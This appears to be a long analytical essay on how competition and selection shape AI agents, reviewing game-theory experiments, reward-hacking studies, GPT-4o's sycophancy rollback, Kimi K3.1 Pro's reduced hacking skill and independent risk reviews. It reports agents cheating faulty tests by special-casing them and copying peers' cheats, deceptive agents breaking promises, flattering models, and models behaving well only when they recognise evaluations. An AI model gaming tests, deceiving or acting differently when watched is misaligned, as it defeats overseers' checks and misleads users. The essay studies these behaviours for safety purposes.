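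Luck alone can eliminate most lineages of agents. Each run began with 20 founders. In the neutral version, where no lineage had any advantage, only 6.7 founders on average still had descendants after 25 rounds. The figure was 5.1 in the market with fines and 1.3 in the market that charged for tokens, where eight of the ten runs ended with every agent descended from a single founder. The disappearance of some lineages is therefore weak evidence that competition selected against their traits.

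Accuracy collapsed under token charges because agents that skipped their working made more mistakes. The correlation between token use and accuracy was 0.78 even in the neutral version, which shows that the link came from the model and not from the market.

Charging for tokens and fining errors at the same time might prevent the collapse, and Pilgrim and colleagues propose testing a market that does both. The careful agents that evolved under fines used 283 more tokens per problem than the terse agents that evolved under token charges, and were right 84 percentage points more often. Careful agents would earn more if the fine for an error were more than about 337 times the price of a token.

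### The donor game

*Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024) reports an early experiment that mixed selection with strategy. Twelve agents played a donor game for twelve rounds. In each round, half the agents could give some of their resources to a recipient, who got twice the amount given. No two agents met more than once, so they couldn't repay each other directly. But a donor could see how much the recipient had given in the previous round, how much the recipient's partner had given in the round before that, and so on for up to three steps.

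At the end of each generation, the richest half of the agents survived. Six new agents read the survivors' strategies and wrote their own, knowing that only the best-performing half would continue. Over ten generations, average wealth rose among Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents, fell slightly among GPT-4o agents, and did not reliably increase among Gemini 1.5 Flash agents.

Cooperation among Claude agents grew in the three runs where the first generation gave away 50%, 53% and 54% of its resources on average. It failed in the two runs where the first generation gave 44% and 47%. This suggests a threshold, but five runs are too few to establish one. If the starting level made no difference, the three successful runs would still have the three highest starting levels by chance one time in ten.

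It is also unclear how much selection contributed. In Claude's best run, generous agents were more likely to survive in only six generations, little better than chance. Newcomers were often more generous than the survivors whose advice they had read, which would have raised donations even if survival had been random. Vallinder and Hughes acknowledge they haven't ruled out this bias. They could have measured it by running a version of the experiment with random survival.

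In another version, donors could punish recipients by spending resources to destroy twice as much of the recipient's wealth. Populations of Claude agents became richer, although they punished in only 0.06% of encounters. Gemini agents punished in 14% of encounters and became much poorer. The option to punish can therefore help one population cooperate but damage another.

### Rules that make cooperation pay

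Newer models defect more consistently when nothing discourages it. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, a small Qwen model, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without step-by-step reasoning. The researchers told each model to maximise its own points in four social dilemmas. In games played only once and without extra rules, the newer models nearly always defected, while GPT-4o, the oldest, cooperated about half the time in most of the games.

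The researchers then added rules that could make cooperation worthwhile for a selfish player. In their prisoner's dilemma, two cooperators get 2 each and two defectors get 1 each. A lone defector gets 3 and its victim gets 0. If the players sign a contract under which any defector pays the other player 2, a lone defector keeps only 1 and its victim ends up with 2. If both defect, the payments cancel out. Under the contract, each player gets 2 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, whatever the other does.

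A mediator can achieve the same result without payments. Each player may let a program choose for it, and the program cooperates if both players delegate and defects if only one does. A player that refuses to delegate therefore cannot exploit one that does. In the experiment, the agents proposed their own contracts and mediators and voted on which to use. Other versions of the experiment let the same players meet repeatedly or showed them a new partner's past behaviour.

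Tewolde and colleagues also used 1,000 steps of replicator dynamics to calculate what would happen if users kept moving to whichever models earned more. The table gives average payoffs on a scale where 0 means everyone defects and 1 means everyone cooperates.

| Rule | All models equally common | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repeated meetings | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediator | 0.70 | 1.00 |
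| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Reputation, partner's own record | 0.32 | Not tested |
| Reputation, with earlier partners' records | 0.23 | Not tested |

Selection made outcomes worse without rules. With rules, it made them much better and brought the frequency of cooperation to 90–100%. GPT-4o's decline helps explain both results. Its share of the population shrank without rules because it cooperated with models that exploited it, and with contracts because it sometimes defected when cooperating would have given it a better result. Selection changed only how common each model was, and the models did not learn during these calculations.

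A model's early success can also mislead buyers who compare models only at the start. In the public goods game with contracts, Qwen earned the second-highest payoff when all the models were equally common, but the second-lowest after selection had changed the mix of models.

Reputation worked much less well than theory predicts. All these rules can in principle sustain full cooperation, but agents cooperated less when they saw more of the history behind a partner's record. Vallinder and Hughes found the opposite with older models, which cooperated less when the history was shortened. Marketplaces therefore can't assume that publishing agents' records will make the agents cooperate. The program always enforced the contracts, an advantage that real contracts often lack.

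### Large, anonymous groups

In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied larger groups without contracts, mediators or individual reputations. They simulated 512 users who each ran Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite or GPT-5.4 Mini and told it to be either selfish or collective-minded. The models wrote their strategies as code in advance. During a game, an agent could see how many others had cooperated in the last round, but not which ones.

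After each set of games, every user compared results with one random user and sometimes adopted that user's model and instruction. If the difference in their payoffs was d, on a scale from 0 to 1, the probability of copying was:

**p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵈ)**

A user had a 52.5% chance of copying someone who had earned 0.1 more, and a 47.5% chance of copying someone who had earned 0.1 less. Selection was therefore weak and luck played a large part, but small differences can add up over the 2,000 generations in each simulation.

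The researchers used three social dilemmas. In the public goods game, the program doubled the players' contributions and shared the total equally. In the collective risk game, all players got a benefit if at least half of them contributed. In the common pool game, players harvested a shared resource that recovered only if they didn't take too much. The table shows the group's total earnings at the end, on a scale where 0% is the worst possible total and 100% is the best.

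| Game | Earnings, groups of 4 | Selfish users | Earnings, groups of 64 | Selfish users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 65% | 60% | 4% | 89% |
| Collective risk | 57% | 82% | 23% | 91% |
| Common pool | 91% | 44% | 15% | 81% |

Cooperation is less rewarding in a large public goods group. A player who contributes 1 gets back 0.50 in a group of four but only 0.03 in a group of 64. Cooperators are also less likely to avoid defectors. If half the users are collective-minded, one in sixteen random groups of four consists entirely of them and does very well, but a group of 64 almost never does. An agent that withholds its contribution to punish defectors also hurts the cooperators in its group.

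The common pool result shows why an instruction to be selfish differs from a selfish trait. Groups of four came close to the best possible outcome even though 44% of users had chosen the selfish instruction. Most of those users ran Gemini, whose selfish strategies did little harm in small groups.

Willis and colleagues cite a similar case outside the laboratory, in which AI web crawlers competed to download training data from small code-hosting sites and brought some of them down with too many requests. Each crawler gained from taking more data, and the sites apparently had no effective way to limit the total.

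### Tournaments among aggressive and cooperative agents

Aggressive agents do much worse in long games between two players, where a victim can retaliate directly against the aggressor. Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) had GPT-5.4 Mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two Gemini models (2.5 Flash and 3.1 Pro) write aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies for a 1,000-round prisoner's dilemma. A follow-up, *Not a Monolith* (Zúñiga Bolívar, 2026), repeated the tournament with four Chinese models: DeepSeek V4 Pro, Qwen3-Max, Kimi K2.5 and GLM-5.1.

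Selection followed a Moran process. At each step, one of the twelve agents is copied, and the copy replaces a random agent. More successful agents are more likely to be copied. This continues until all twelve have the same attitude. Chance strongly affects the outcome in such a small population, but its effect is easy to calculate. If every attitude earned the same, each one's chance of taking over would equal its starting share, so four aggressive agents out of twelve would take over in a third of the runs.

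The table shows how often aggressive agents took over in 500 runs. The ranges cover four models and three ways of asking for a strategy. In some tournaments, the program added mistakes by reversing each move with 10% probability.

| Starting population | By luck alone | Western models | Chinese models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 of 12 aggressive | 33% | 2–27% | 1–23% |
| 4 of 12 aggressive, with mistakes | 33% | 14–40% | 25–44% |
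| 8 of 12 aggressive | 67% | 12–65% | 17–70% |
| 8 of 12 aggressive, with mistakes | 67% | 52–77% | 55–80% |

Qwen's strategies show why aggression usually failed when no agent made mistakes. When Qwen received a direct request, its aggressive agents earned about 1 point per round against everyone because their partners retaliated. Cooperative and neutral agents earned 3 with each other and 1 against aggressors. Even when eight of the twelve agents were aggressive, a cooperative agent averaged about 1.5 points and an aggressive one 1.0. From that start, aggressors took over in 19% of runs without mistakes and 77% of runs when the program added them. Mistakes can set off retaliation between agents that would otherwise cooperate, which removes much of their advantage over aggressors.

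Random drift largely decided whether cooperative or neutral agents won. When no mistakes occurred, Qwen's cooperative and neutral agents earned the same, and in balanced populations they took over in 46% and 53% of runs. These figures provide almost no evidence about which attitude selection favours.

Results varied somewhat by the model's developer. When strategies were requested directly and the starting population was balanced, aggressors took over in 1% of runs with Qwen and 9% with DeepSeek. The average was 5% for both Western and Chinese models, so the developer mattered more than the country. Zúñiga Bolívar concluded from the Western tournaments that the developer was the strongest predictor of the outcome, but how the strategies were requested seems to have mattered at least as much. When the starting majority was aggressive, Claude's aggressors took over in 12% of runs after a direct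 request and in 59% when Claude had first criticised and revised its strategies. With direct requests, the rate varied less across the four Western models, from 12% to 36%.

Some of the apparent differences between Western models may also reflect programming ability, because each provider's model translated its own strategies into code. GPT-5.4 Mini translated every strategy in the Chinese tournament, which avoided this problem. Neither tournament shows which model would beat the others in a market, since each population contained strategies from only one model.

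### Agents that read code or send messages

Agents could find it easier to cooperate if they could read each other's code before a game and see how a partner will respond. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) tested this idea, first by asking language models to read 239 strategies for the prisoner's dilemma and predict whether each would keep cooperating with a partner that always cooperated. The best model was right 88% of the time when the researchers hid the strategies' names, and 84% when they also scrambled every other name in the code.

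Agents running on Kimi K2 then wrote programs to play for them, and each program could read its opponent's code. One type of agent tried only to maximise its payoff. A cooperative type tried to maximise its payoff without deceiving or exploiting its opponent, and a deceptive type misled opponents when this was useful. Each pair played ten games of ten rounds, and the agents could rewrite their programs between games.

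Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner used the average payoffs in replicator dynamics. In the prisoner's dilemma, all-cooperative and all-deceptive populations were both stable, so the starting mix determined which type took over. In the Coin Game, two players collect coloured coins on a grid, and a player loses 2 points whenever the opponent takes a coin of the player's colour. Simple payoff maximisers took over this game from every starting mix, so open code didn't guarantee cooperation. The programs also relied much less on reading code after the first game, and agents responded mainly to their opponents' past moves.

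Messages can help both honest and deceptive agents. In *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games*, Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026) gave neutral, benevolent or deceptive instructions to agents running on Gemma-3-12B, a small open model. Pairs played 30 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, and the program reversed 10% of their moves. In half the games, the players could send each other a message every round.

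Benevolent agents never broke a promise to cooperate, and neutral agents broke about 1% of theirs, so their messages helped partners tell a mistake from a betrayal. Deceptive agents broke 84% of their promises. The table shows the average payoff per round when messages were allowed.

| | Against neutral | Against deceptive | Against benevolent |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Neutral** | 2.33 | 1.55 | 1.84 |
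| **Deceptive** | 1.69 | 1.45 | 1.63 |
| **Benevolent** | 2.34 | 1.68 | 1.90 |

Deceivers did worst against every type, so they died out under replicator dynamics. Benevolent agents did best, but their lead over neutral agents was sometimes tiny. When the researchers resampled their games to allow for chance, an all-benevolent population was stable in 70% of resamples. In games without messages, an all-deceptive population was stable in 26% of resamples.

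The result changed when four agents shared a resource. In each round, an agent could harvest apples for itself or clean up waste that would otherwise reduce everyone's harvest. When the agents could exchange messages, a lone deceiver among three benevolent agents earned 7.13 per round, up from 3.76 without messages, while each benevolent agent's earnings fell from 2.14 to 1.38. The deceiver often promised to clean and then harvested, and the others cleaned more. They could have stopped cooperating with it in the prisoner's dilemma, but here they couldn't keep it away from the apples. The researchers didn't apply selection to this game, but its payoffs suggest that deceivers could spread, since deceptive agents also earned more when three of them shared the resource with one benevolent agent.

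### Cheating that spreads by imitation

A habit can also spread through a population without any agent replacing another. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems with one faulty test that correct code always failed. Their instructions were not to tailor their code to the tests and to report any task they couldn't complete. Some agents cheated anyway, for example by writing a program that recognised the faulty test and returned the wrong answer needed to pass it. Most of the 17 experiments used an OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna.

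When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. When they worked in teams and could read one another's earlier submissions, 94% of those that had seen a teammate's cheat marked as accepted also cheated, compared with 4% of those that had seen only honest work.

However, 33% of team agents had already cheated in the first round, when there was nothing to copy. Vaid traced this to a sentence in the team instructions, where agents read that the system would accept code that passed the visible tests. When Vaid gave this sentence to agents working alone, 30 of 68 cheated. So telling an agent how the system judges its work can encourage cheating even when the agent has seen no cheating to copy.

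An agent that sees a teammate's cheat learns how to cheat and also that cheating appears to be allowed. To separate these two effects, Vaid showed agents the same cheat with different labels. Of the agents told that the system had accepted the cheat, 96% copied it, compared with 68% when they were also told that an audit had reversed the decision. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that then saw these cheats cheated. Rejecting a cheat therefore helps, but other agents can still learn the method if they can read it.

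Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, where each agent could see the work of six neighbours without labels. One planted agent in each network always cheated. On the first problem, the share of cheaters rose from 11% to 30% in three rounds. Agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the rest. On a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule, so the spread of cheating depended heavily on the task.

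Every agent stayed in the population whether it cheated or not, so none of this was selection between agents. In the Price equation, the whole change belongs in the transmission term. Selection alone would have produced the same rise from 11% to 30% only if each cheater had left about 1.5 times as many copies as an honest agent in every round. Something like selection did act on the pieces of code, since agents copied accepted cheats more often than rejected ones.

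Selection could make the problem worse. Honest code always failed the faulty test, so a company that copied agents with many accepted submissions would favour cheats. Cheating would spread this way only if the copies inherited the habit. When agents that had seen an accepted cheat moved to a new problem in the same conversation, 70% cheated, compared with 32% of agents that hadn't seen one. When fresh agents received only the earlier agents' notes, 39% cheated. Copying an agent's full memory might pass on much more of the habit than copying its notes.

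Honest agents could limit the damage by warning their teammates about the faulty test. In one experiment with an unlabelled cheat, the number of agents that cheated fell from 61 of 80 without a warning to 12 with one warning and 2 with two. But when the record showed that the system had accepted the cheat, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test without needing a warning in all 84 trials where it saw an accepted cheat.

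### How much small games reveal about deployment

The rules often mattered more than the choice of model. Sonnet 4.6 produced accurate agents in one market and inaccurate ones in another, and selection among the same six models in *CoopEval* led to almost complete defection or almost complete cooperation, depending on the rules. This comparison is somewhat unfair because the rules differed more than the models did. Even so, the results suggest that companies shouldn't rely on a model to behave well in a new setting because it behaved well in another.

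The models' rankings also change from study to study. GPT-4o was the least cooperative model in the donor game, but its successor GPT-5.4 Mini was among the most cooperative in the tournaments. Vaid notes that other researchers found that Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did. Some of these differences may come from newer versions and some from the tasks, so testing the model a company plans to use is more reliable than going by the laboratory's reputation. Testing one agent at a time could also miss cheating, since Vaid's agents rarely cheated alone.

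The starting mix of agents matters most when more than one outcome is stable, as in the prisoner's dilemma with readable code. In such cases, early choices by a few large companies could determine which behaviour becomes common. If one type wins whatever the starting mix, as payoff maximisers did in the Coin Game, releasing more cooperative agents at the beginning would only delay that outcome.

Most of these experiments can't show whether competition would create selfish agents, because the researchers wrote the instructions for selfish, aggressive or deceptive types themselves and then calculated which would win. Only the arithmetic markets and the donor game allowed new traits to arise, through copying with changes, and neither involved developers who inspected the agents and retrained the bad ones.

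The games also simplify how people choose AI systems. In Willis and colleagues' experiments, users cared only about payoffs and could switch models freely. The agents often knew the exact payoffs, and the prisoner's dilemma is so famous that their training data probably includes a great deal about how to play it. To save money, several researchers used small models or limited how long the models could reason, and more capable agents might find ways to cheat or cooperate that these did not.

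The social dilemmas count only the players' payoffs, so agents can score high on cooperation while harming outsiders, as companies do when they collude on prices.

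## What the market for AI products rewards today

Researchers running an experiment can count every copy and see why each agent failed, but companies seldom publish which versions they discarded or why customers left. The evidence from 2025 and 2026 therefore comes mostly from decisions that companies chose to explain, outside reviews of their work, and public records of openly downloadable models.

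### Flattery and attachment in GPT-4o

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, as OpenAI acknowledged in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

The flattery got through two rounds of selection. The first was training, where OpenAI had added a new score for the model's answers, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, and the company believes that this and other changes weakened the main score, which had kept flattery in check. The second was a trial with a small number of users, who seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but none of the tests before release specifically measured flattery. OpenAI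 gave more weight to the users' response and released the new version.

OpenAI reversed that decision within days. By Sunday, April 27, the company could see that something was wrong, and it changed the system prompt that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people use ChatGPT each week, so the trait spread to a huge number of conversations and then disappeared almost as quickly.

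Users initially reacted better to the flattering version, but the developer used its own judgement and removed it. A thumbs-up records how a user feels about a single answer, so it misses harm that appears months later, and whether flattery is selfish depends on that harm.

A more gradual increase in flattery might have gone unnoticed. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in its first year. Suppose each update makes flattering answers 5% more common, and testers notice only a jump of 20% or more. Five updates would then raise flattery by 28% without testers noticing. OpenAI has promised to test for sycophancy before each release and to block a launch over bad behaviour even when users like the model. Those tests will catch gradual change only if they compare each version with a fixed standard, not just with the previous version.

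When OpenAI launched GPT-5 on August 7, 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many users protested, and within about a day the chief executive, Sam Altman, said that paying subscribers could have the old model back. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, 2026, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day.

The campaign kept the model in use for about six more months, which increased its fitness. When OpenAI announced the retirement, it said that some subscribers had preferred GPT-4o's warmth and conversational style, and that their feedback had shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. ChatGPT users lost the old weights, but a trait they liked may have passed to the successors by imitation. Warmth is different from flattery, but if the two tend to come together in training, a developer that copies warmth may also get some flattery.

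### Kimi K3.1 Pro and its missing hacking lessons

Developers sometimes weaken a capability on purpose. In October 2026, the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3.1 Pro, a further-trained version of Kimi K3, and promised to publish the weights by November 4. Moonshot had removed cyberattack material from the training data, as Constantin reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). This lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%.

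Kimi K3 had scored 33% on that test. The new model scored 48 points higher and would have scored 57.5 points higher without the removal, so Moonshot gave up about a sixth of the increase. Moonshot announced the cut amid growing fear that autonomous AI would make hacking much easier, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026).

The sacrifice probably lost Moonshot few customers. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* reports a score of 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, ahead of GPT-6 Astra at 58.2% and just behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4%. Most people who pay for a coding agent want software that works and have no use for an attack. The case is therefore good evidence that a developer will give up a dangerous skill that customers barely miss, but it provides little evidence about skills that customers would pay for. Maier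 (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, calls such a frank account unusual for a model launch, so rivals evidently feel little pressure to publish one.

Maier also pointed out that nobody outside Moonshot could check its figures until the weights came out. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has since tested the model on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for an agent to attack. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the model did about as well on three new ranges as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released in June. No open-weight model had reached that level before. Neither model completed AISI's hardest range.

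Only a few months earlier, British and American testers had found the previous Kimi far behind. It scored 32.2% overall, against an average of 76.2% for the top US models (Shen, 2026, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). The two Kimi models took different tests, so their scores don't show how much Kimi improved. Still, its hacking skill rose sharply in one generation while Moonshot was trying to limit it, probably because Moonshot trained the model intensively on programming. Finding a flaw in order to fix it takes much the same skill as finding one to exploit.

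Moonshot's restraint may not last in copies of the model either. AISI notes that users can remove the safeguards from published weights, and people already publish versions of open models that have been altered to stop refusing requests. Removing knowledge from a model is harder to undo than training it to refuse, but someone with the missing material could train a copy on it. Download counts could begin to show whether altered copies attract more users than the original, and so whether selection favors them.

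### Are companies racing towards better alignment?

Rinehart (2026), in *AI Has Been A Race to the Bottom, Towards Alignment*, argues that competition has pushed AI companies towards alignment, which is how well a model's behaviour matches what people intend. In Rinehart's account, the pressure to release new models has also given companies strong reasons to build better tools for aligning them. Critics of these companies often describe a race to the bottom instead, in which each firm skimps on safety to release its models sooner.

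Rinehart's main example is Petri, an AI agent that audits other models. It puts a model through realistic conversations designed to bring out deception, sabotage, flattery and other bad behaviour, and another model scores the results. Misalignment scores fell sharply during 2025 for models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, even as the models became more capable. Rinehart names xAI as an exception and warns that the trend may not continue. Boudry cites Rinehart's article as a sign that domestication is working "as advertised".

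Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, wrote in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025) that most current language models were "pretty well aligned", though he remained very worried about future ones.

But competition may not have caused the scores to fall. Researchers might have made the same progress in a less competitive industry, and a company has reason to fix an agent that sabotages work even if it has no rivals. If customers favour well-aligned models, xAI should have lost business to its competitors, but Rinehart gives no figures on that.

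The scores are also open to doubt. Rinehart quotes Jan Leike, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, saying that Petri provides a metric "to hill-climb on", meaning that developers can adjust a model repeatedly to improve its score. Developers therefore select for a low score, whether or not good behaviour comes with it. Cotra (2026) warns in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught models to game alignment benchmarks.

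Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of tempting situations, and training teaches it to behave well only when it recognises a test. If it recognises 60% of the tests, its measured rate of misbehaviour falls to 4%, but the rate its customers experience stays at 10%. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists a version of this problem among its limitations: the company's models may recognise evaluations more often than it believes.

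An outside review of that report only partly supports Rinehart's claim. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the company's conclusion that misalignment in its models posed a low risk of catastrophe as of July 2026. The reviewers, who work for the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, guessed that Anthropic was right, but mainly because its models weren't yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less credit to its safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also doubted that the company's methods would detect a higher risk.

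This review was fairly light and used only Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither. If the reviewers are right, low risk in 2026 is poor evidence that competition selects for safe behaviour, because the same models with more ability might be dangerous. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic had raised its own rating of the risk from "very low" to "low" since its previous report. This is consistent with Rinehart's figures, because a model can misbehave less often and still pose a greater risk if each failure could do more damage.

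Rinehart's claim is most convincing for misbehaviour that customers can see. A company will soon notice if its coding agent deletes files, and may switch to a rival. It is much less likely to notice an agent that behaves well until a rare opportunity to misbehave arises.

A dramatic incident is also weak evidence for the opposite view. METR reported in August 2026 that the OpenAI agents behind the Hugging Face break-in seemed preoccupied with how the evaluation scored them. Hundreds of agents took part, but they belonged to one company and ran in one evaluation, so they are closer to one observation than to hundreds. Showing that the preoccupation had spread would require finding that models with more of it left more successors than models with less. OpenAI might instead train it out of the next version. If the habit kept appearing in unrelated model lineages, that would suggest training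 on scores tends to produce it.

### Competition and outside scrutiny

Competition also affects how much companies reveal about their models. In October 2026, Anthropic began giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it wants to be publicly accountable but can't publish everything, because some details would help criminals or are commercially sensitive. It had also signed a White House accord in which AI companies pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators.

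METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) soon showed the limits of this arrangement. It examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative for those conclusions, saying it could help other developers move faster. The redactions may have been reasonable, since publishing a faster way to build AI could increase the danger, but they mean that customers and rival companies' safety teams have to take METR's word for much of the case.

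METR's companion review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), also found that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe through automated research, but it found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. According to ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026), Anthropic was by then developing AI twice as fast as a year earlier, although its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for a slowdown.

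Cotra notes that both OpenAI and Anthropic reported slowing part of their training to improve safety after a series of incidents in 2026. Slowing down in response to incidents does nothing about behaviour that hasn't yet caused one.

### What changes along the family lines of open models

Public records on Hugging Face let researchers trace open models from parent to descendant. Laufer and colleagues traced, for example, the family of Granite 3.1, an IBM language model, and found 146 recorded descendants over as many as five generations. Eighteen were direct descendants of the original, and only two of those had descendants of their own.

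Across the study as a whole, several traits tended to change in a consistent direction.

| Trait | Usual change from parent to descendant |
|---|---|
| Licence | From restrictive or commercial terms to looser ones, or to terms that require adapters to share their work |
| Languages | From many to a few, most often English |
| Documentation | About half as long, and more often written automatically |
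| Task | From basic processing of text or speech, through generation and translation, towards classification |

About 15% of descendants had a different licence from their parent, and 23% had a different task. The changes were far from random, since a single ordering of the twenty most common licences fitted 132 of the 140 typical switches between them.

Some of the licence changes remove restrictions that the original developer wanted to keep on adapted models. Google's licence for its Gemma models forbids certain uses and requires anyone who passes on an adapted model to pass on the terms as well. When adapters changed this licence, they most often chose one without these provisions, which may breach Google's terms. Laufer and colleagues suggest that the pull towards openness outweighs the fear of legal enforcement.

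The paper describes these trends as models evolving under pressure from their environment. That is a reasonable description, but in the Price equation the change counts as transmission, not selection. Suppose half of all parent models have restrictive licences, every parent leaves the same number of descendants, and 15% of the restrictive parents' descendants switch to looser terms. The share of restrictive licences falls from 50% to 42.5% in one generation, even though neither kind of licence gave a model any advantage.

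To find selection, one would have to ask which parent models have more descendants. The study's one hint is that models with no recorded relatives lack documentation far more often than models in a family. Developers may prefer to build on well-documented models, in which case selection favours documentation while careless copying erodes it. But the software people use to adapt models often writes a short description automatically, which would produce the same pattern without any preference. Well-known companies also tend to write longer descriptions, and developers may choose those companies' models for other reasons.

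Which model is most successful also depends on the measure. At the time of the snapshot, the most downloaded model on the platform detected explicit images, perhaps because websites use it for moderation. FLUX.1-dev, an image generator, had the most models built directly on it. A trait that keeps a model in use may therefore do little to make people build on it.

The traits in the study don't include honesty, obedience or a tendency to seek resources. The researchers compared labels and descriptions, and did not run the models. Their dataset is public, so someone could count the descendants of parent models of similar size and age, then test a sample of those parents for deception or flattery. That would come much closer to measuring selection on the traits Hendrycks and his critics argue about.

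### Who has the most influence over what gets copied?

For closed models, developers currently seem to have the most influence over which versions stay in use. OpenAI could withdraw a version of GPT-4o from hundreds of millions of people in about a day, and users who liked it could not keep a copy. Customers influence developers' decisions through spending and complaints, and sometimes reverse them, but they can choose only among the versions a developer offers.

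Once an open model's weights are released, that power passes to many breeders with different aims. The UK published its test of Kimi K3.1 Pro about a month after Moonshot was due to release the weights, too late to affect that decision. A government that tests a closed model has more time to influence the developer's decisions, provided that the developer is willing or legally required to take the findings into account.

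Developers test candidate models before release and usually publish results only for the one they choose. Their dominance makes this gap in the evidence especially serious. Suppose one company compares ten candidates and releases the most honest, while another has ten equally honest candidates and releases the one that users like best. The released models could look the same to outsiders, although only the first company selected for honesty. Calculating the covariance in the Price equation requires data on the rejected candidates as well as the released ones.

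Companies also hold most of the evidence about customers. They routinely test different versions of a product on different groups of users, and could report whether people who got a more flattering or less candid version were more likely to renew after six months. OpenAI's account of GPT-4o covers only a small trial before launch and a few days after it. That was enough time to learn that people enjoyed the flattery, but not whether they would have kept paying for it.
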